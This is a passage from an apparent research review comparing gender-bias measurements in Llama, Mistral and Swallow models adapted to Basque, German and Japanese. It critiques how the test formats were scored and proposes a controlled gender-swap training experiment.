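When Murillo and colleagues had both models translate, Latxa 3.1 matched Basque employment better than Llama did, most likely because of the Basque text it was trained on. That text was the only part of the adaptation data with much information about Basque society, and it also improved the model's Basque. The English instructions probably mostly repeated associations that Llama already had. However, some of them were translation exercises, and Murillo and colleagues suggest that training for translation improves how well a model tracks employment.

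The adaptation may also have affected the model's Spanish, and the translation test requires the model to choose Spanish forms. The 8B version with English instructions dropped from 76.8% to 72.7% on a set of Spanish tests. Going by the published recipe, a new vocabulary is not the cause, because the recipe doesn't include one.

Sainz and colleagues trained 17 experimental 8B models with different combinations of starting model, text and instructions. Two of these models could help separate the effects of better Basque from those of knowledge of Basque society.

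| Further training of Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | Reading (Belebele) | Grammar | Language exams | Basque culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 69.6% | 34.1% | 45.0% |
| Basque instructions only | 78.0% | 83.7% | 38.4% | 43.0% |
| Basque text only | 77.3% | 92.7% | 52.1% | 66.3% |

The model trained only on Basque instructions read Basque about as well as the one trained only on Basque text, but it knew no more about Basque culture than the original Llama. Its instructions were translations of Llama's own English ones, so they taught it the language without much local content. If both models tracked Basque employment better than Llama in the translation test, better reading would be the likely cause. If only the model trained on Basque text did, the content of that text would be the more likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because the instruction-only model scored much lower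 on language exams and might misread more occupation names.

### A German model and its base

*Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five new German datasets. The models included a matched pair, Mistral Nemo Instruct and a Sauerkraut model adapted to German by fine-tuning the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo.

The first dataset is a German version of BBQ with common first names. In the second, models agree or disagree with sexist and anti-sexist statements. In two more, models describe a fictional person, given either a stereotyped detail, such as a job on a construction site, or no detail.

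| Test | Measure | Mistral Nemo | Sauerkraut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | Bias score (positive = stereotyped) | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous questions | Accuracy | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Clarified questions | Bias score | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clarified questions | Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Statements about women | Sexist responses | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Statements about men | Sexist responses | 0.04 | 0.04 |
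| Person with a stereotyped detail | Gender fits the stereotype | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Person without details | Share of women | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Person without details | Gender matches the noun in the prompt | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The fifth dataset has models write about named men and women. Its results are typical words instead of a single score. Across the models, football appeared more with men, and art and fashion more with women.

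The bias score on ambiguous questions fell by almost 80%, but mainly because Sauerkraut answered "unknown" far more often. Dividing each score by the share of answers that named someone, as with Llama-eus, gives a tilt towards the stereotype of

$$\frac{0.14}{0.44}\approx 32\%\quad\text{for Nemo},\qquad \frac{0.03}{0.07}\approx 43\%\quad\text{for Sauerkraut}.$$

Because of rounding, Sauerkraut's tilt could be between 33% and 54%, but there is no sign that it fell. A user would still see far fewer stereotyped answers from Sauerkraut.

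Sauerkraut often replied in full sentences that mentioned both people, and the researchers' program counted any answer it could not assign as "unknown". Some of the model's answers were therefore wrongly counted as "unknown", which explains at least part of the drop in accuracy on clarified questions. If the program miscounted the same proportion of answers on ambiguous questions, about one in five, the true bias score would be only slightly higher, at about 0.04.

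The descriptions of people hardly changed. Each model wrote about 2,000 descriptions without a stereotyped detail, so the one-point difference in the share of women is well within the margin of error of about 3 points. Nemo itself was one of the two classifiers used to determine the person's gender, but the combined method was 95% accurate on a small sample the researchers checked by hand.

The influence of grammar did change. The prompts for these descriptions used either *die Person*, which is grammatically feminine, or *der Mensch*, which is masculine, and both can refer to anyone. Assuming half the prompts used each noun, Nemo described a woman about 43% of the time after *die Person* and 13% after *der Mensch*, while Sauerkraut did so about 35% and 23% of the time. German fine-tuning seems to have made the model less dependent on the noun's grammatical gender without changing its overall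 preference for men. This result is tentative because there were only six prompts.

In the same study, the researchers also compared two models with no German training, Llama 3.1 8B and an "uncensored" version altered so that it no longer refuses requests. The share of women in descriptions without details fell from 71% to 38%, while the share of stereotyped descriptions stayed about the same (60% and 58%). Damage to safety training can therefore shift the overall balance of men and women much more than German fine-tuning did here. If adapting a model to a language also weakens its safety training, researchers could mistake the resulting shift for something the model learned from the new text.

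### Instruction tuning after adaptation

Several studies of adapted models compare versions with and without instruction tuning but leave out the model the developers started from. *GG-BBQ* (Satheesh, Klug and colleagues, 2025) tested two German-adapted models, Llama3-German-8B and leo-hessianai-13b, on a German version of the gender questions in BBQ. It did not test the models they were adapted from, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B, so it has no before-and-after comparison for either.

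The effect of instruction tuning on the German models depended on how the questions referred to people. With words such as "man" and "woman", tuning raised the bias score on ambiguous questions from 0.19 to 0.36 for Llama3-German-8B and from 0.08 to 0.12 for leo-hessianai-13b. With first names, all ten models in the study were biased against the stereotype, and tuning strengthened this bias in the two German models, from −0.59 to −0.87 and from −0.39 to −0.49 respectively.

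The results for names look like an artefact. More than 99% of the wrong answers from the tuned version of Llama3-German-8B went against the stereotype, and so did all the wrong answers from Mistral 7B Instruct. Real associations would rarely be this uniform across questions about different stereotypes. An error in the order or labelling of the answers could produce this pattern, though Satheesh and colleagues reach no conclusion about the cause.

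The Japanese evidence has a similar gap. *Swallow* is a family of Llama models with continued pretraining on Japanese. *Analyzing Social Biases in Japanese Large Language Models* (Yanaka, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested six Swallow models on JBBQ, a Japanese version of BBQ with 50,856 questions in five categories. For the largest model based on Llama 3, the effect of instruction tuning on the bias score for ambiguous questions changed direction depending on how many solved examples the prompt contained.

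| Prompt | Bias without tuning | Bias with tuning | Tilt without tuning | Tilt with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 16.0 | 26.4 | 19% | 39% |
| Three examples | 48.5 | 23.1 | 76% | 83% |

The tuned model had a higher tilt in both cases, as calculated here from the published scores. With three examples, the tuned model had a lower bias score only because it answered "unknown" twice as often. When the researchers also asked for step-by-step reasoning, both models answered "unknown" to about 99% of the ambiguous questions, and the bias almost disappeared.

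These scores provide little evidence about gender, because only 8% of JBBQ questions concern gender, while 55% concern age. The researchers report results by category only for the tuned model with three examples, where the ambiguous bias score was 6.8 for gender and 32.1 for age. The reversal may therefore come mostly from the age questions.

*Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective* (Yanaka, He and colleagues, 2025) tested four models based on Llama 3.1, two with 8 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. The questions combined gender with attributes such as nationality and income. Instruction tuning raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 29% to 85% for the larger model but only from 31% to 35% for the smaller one. On questions about the marriage market, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 29% to 21%.

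A warning against bias raised the large tuned model's accuracy on ambiguous questions from 85% to 92%, but lowered it on clarified ones from 87% to 76%. The warning apparently made the model answer "unknown" even when the text contained the answer. A study that used only ambiguous questions would have found the improvement and missed the decline.

Neither Japanese study tested an original Llama model, as the later one acknowledges, so their results cannot show whether training on Japanese text raised, lowered or preserved the original model's bias. Running the original models on the same questions would provide the missing comparison without new test material.

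### How test conditions can reverse a conclusion

The studies differ in so many conditions that their conclusions are hard to compare. The last three in the table measure only instruction tuning.

| Study | Training compared | Prompt language | Task | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murillo and colleagues | Basque text and instructions added to Llama 3.1 Instruct | Basque | Translation | Basque employment | Closer tracking |
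| Sainz and colleagues | Same | Basque and English | Multiple choice | Correct answer | Little change |
| Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues | Basque text added to Llama 2 | English | Job suggestions | Equal split | More skew |
| Zulaika and Saralegi | Basque text added to Llama 3.1 | Basque | Multiple choice | Equal split of errors | Same gender tilt |
| Kazemi and colleagues | Swahili text and instructions added to Llama 3 | Swahili | Scripts | Direct answers | Less shift towards men |
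| Gnadt and colleagues | German fine-tuning of Mistral Nemo | German | Multiple choice and descriptions | Equal split | More "unknown", same share of women |
| Satheesh and colleagues | Instruction tuning of German models | German | Multiple choice | Equal split of errors | Depends on names or group words |
| Yanaka and colleagues, 2024 | Instruction tuning of Swallow | Japanese | Multiple choice | Equal split of errors | Depends on examples |
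| Yanaka and colleagues, 2025 | Instruction tuning of Swallow | Japanese | Multiple choice | Correct answer | Depends on size and topic |

The first two rows cover the same adaptation of the same model, but one suggests that the adaptation made a difference and the other that it made almost none. The task format could explain this. A model with good alignment training will often answer "unknown" on the multiple-choice test whatever associations it has, but it rarely has that option when translating into Spanish. New associations could therefore appear in the translations but not in the multiple-choice answers.

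The test format also affects what instruction tuning seems to do. It made job recommendations more even, but sometimes raised the bias score in the German and Japanese multiple-choice tests.

Changing the language of the prompt can reverse a result too. Adaptation seemed to halve average bias when Llama-eus was compared with its base model answering in English, but not when both models answered in Basque. In the four-country study, the shift towards men in scripts was far larger in Hindi than in English.

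### A controlled experiment

To separate the effects of the training stages, researchers could start from one model without instruction tuning, such as Llama 3.1 8B. They would train one copy on Basque text, a second on the same text with the genders balanced, and a third on an equal number of tokens of English text of similar kinds. They would then give the same instruction tuning to a copy of each of these three models and of the starting model, for a total of eight models.

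Swapping genders in a random half of the documents would balance the text, so that each occupation appeared about equally often with women and men. For example, Ane would become Aitor, and *emakume* ("woman") would become *gizon* ("man"). Basque suits this method because the articles and adjectives around a name do not change with gender, whereas similar swaps in the Dutch children's stories may have introduced grammatical errors.

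Swapping names would also make some statements about real people false. When Murillo and colleagues wrote masculine and feminine versions of sentences by hand, they replaced highly recognizable names, such as Fernando Alonso, with plausible alternatives where the context allowed. Millions of documents would require an automatic method, which would make more mistakes. The ordinary Basque text should therefore have the same number of names replaced with others of the same gender, such as Ane with Nahia, so that the two texts don't differ in quality as well as gender.

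| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Extra English text and starting model | The effect of more training on English |
| Basque text and extra English text | The effect of Basque rather than English text, including both language and content |
| Basque text and balanced Basque text | The effect of the gender patterns in the Basque text |
| Balanced Basque text and extra English text | The effect of better Basque and of other differences in content |
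| Each model with and without instruction tuning | The effect of the tuning |

Existing studies lack the third comparison. Both models should read Basque equally well, so a difference in their gender choices would have to come from the gender patterns in the text. If they made the same choices but both tracked employment better than the model trained on English, better reading of Basque would be the more likely explanation.

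Instruction tuning could hide a difference that the text produced. Let $G$ be a gender score, such as the correlation with Basque employment. The change that tuning makes to the effect of the text's gender patterns is

$$\left(G^{\text{tuned}}_{\text{Basque}}-G^{\text{tuned}}_{\text{balanced}}\right)-\left(G^{\text{untuned}}_{\text{Basque}}-G^{\text{untuned}}_{\text{balanced}}\right).$$

Suppose that before tuning, the correlation is 0.30 with ordinary Basque text and 0.15 with balanced text, and that after tuning, it is 0.30 and 0.25. The difference falls from 0.15 to 0.05, a change of −0.10, so tuning removed two-thirds of it. Researchers who studied only the tuned models would conclude that the gender patterns in the text had little effect.

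Testing each model at several points during training would help show whether the correlation with employment rises because the model reads better or because it learns new associations between gender and jobs. If the correlation stopped rising when reading-test scores levelled off, better reading would be the likely cause. If it kept rising after that, this would suggest that the model was still learning those associations.

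Researchers should also run every test in both Basque and English. If the model trained on ordinary Basque text also differed in English from the one trained on balanced text, the associations it learned from Basque would have carried over. The tests should include translation, free writing and multiple-choice questions, because a change can appear in one format but not another.

Random variation between training runs could still be mistaken for an effect of the text, so each of the three kinds of training needs several runs with different random seeds. Sainz and colleagues needed 960 GPU hours to continue the pretraining of an 8B model on Basque, and 192 to tune one on English instructions. At those rates, three runs of each kind, including instruction tuning, would take about 10,600 GPU hours, roughly a quarter of the computing time they used for all their models. Explaining Latxa 3.1 would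 take a few more runs, because its developers started from an instruction-tuned model.
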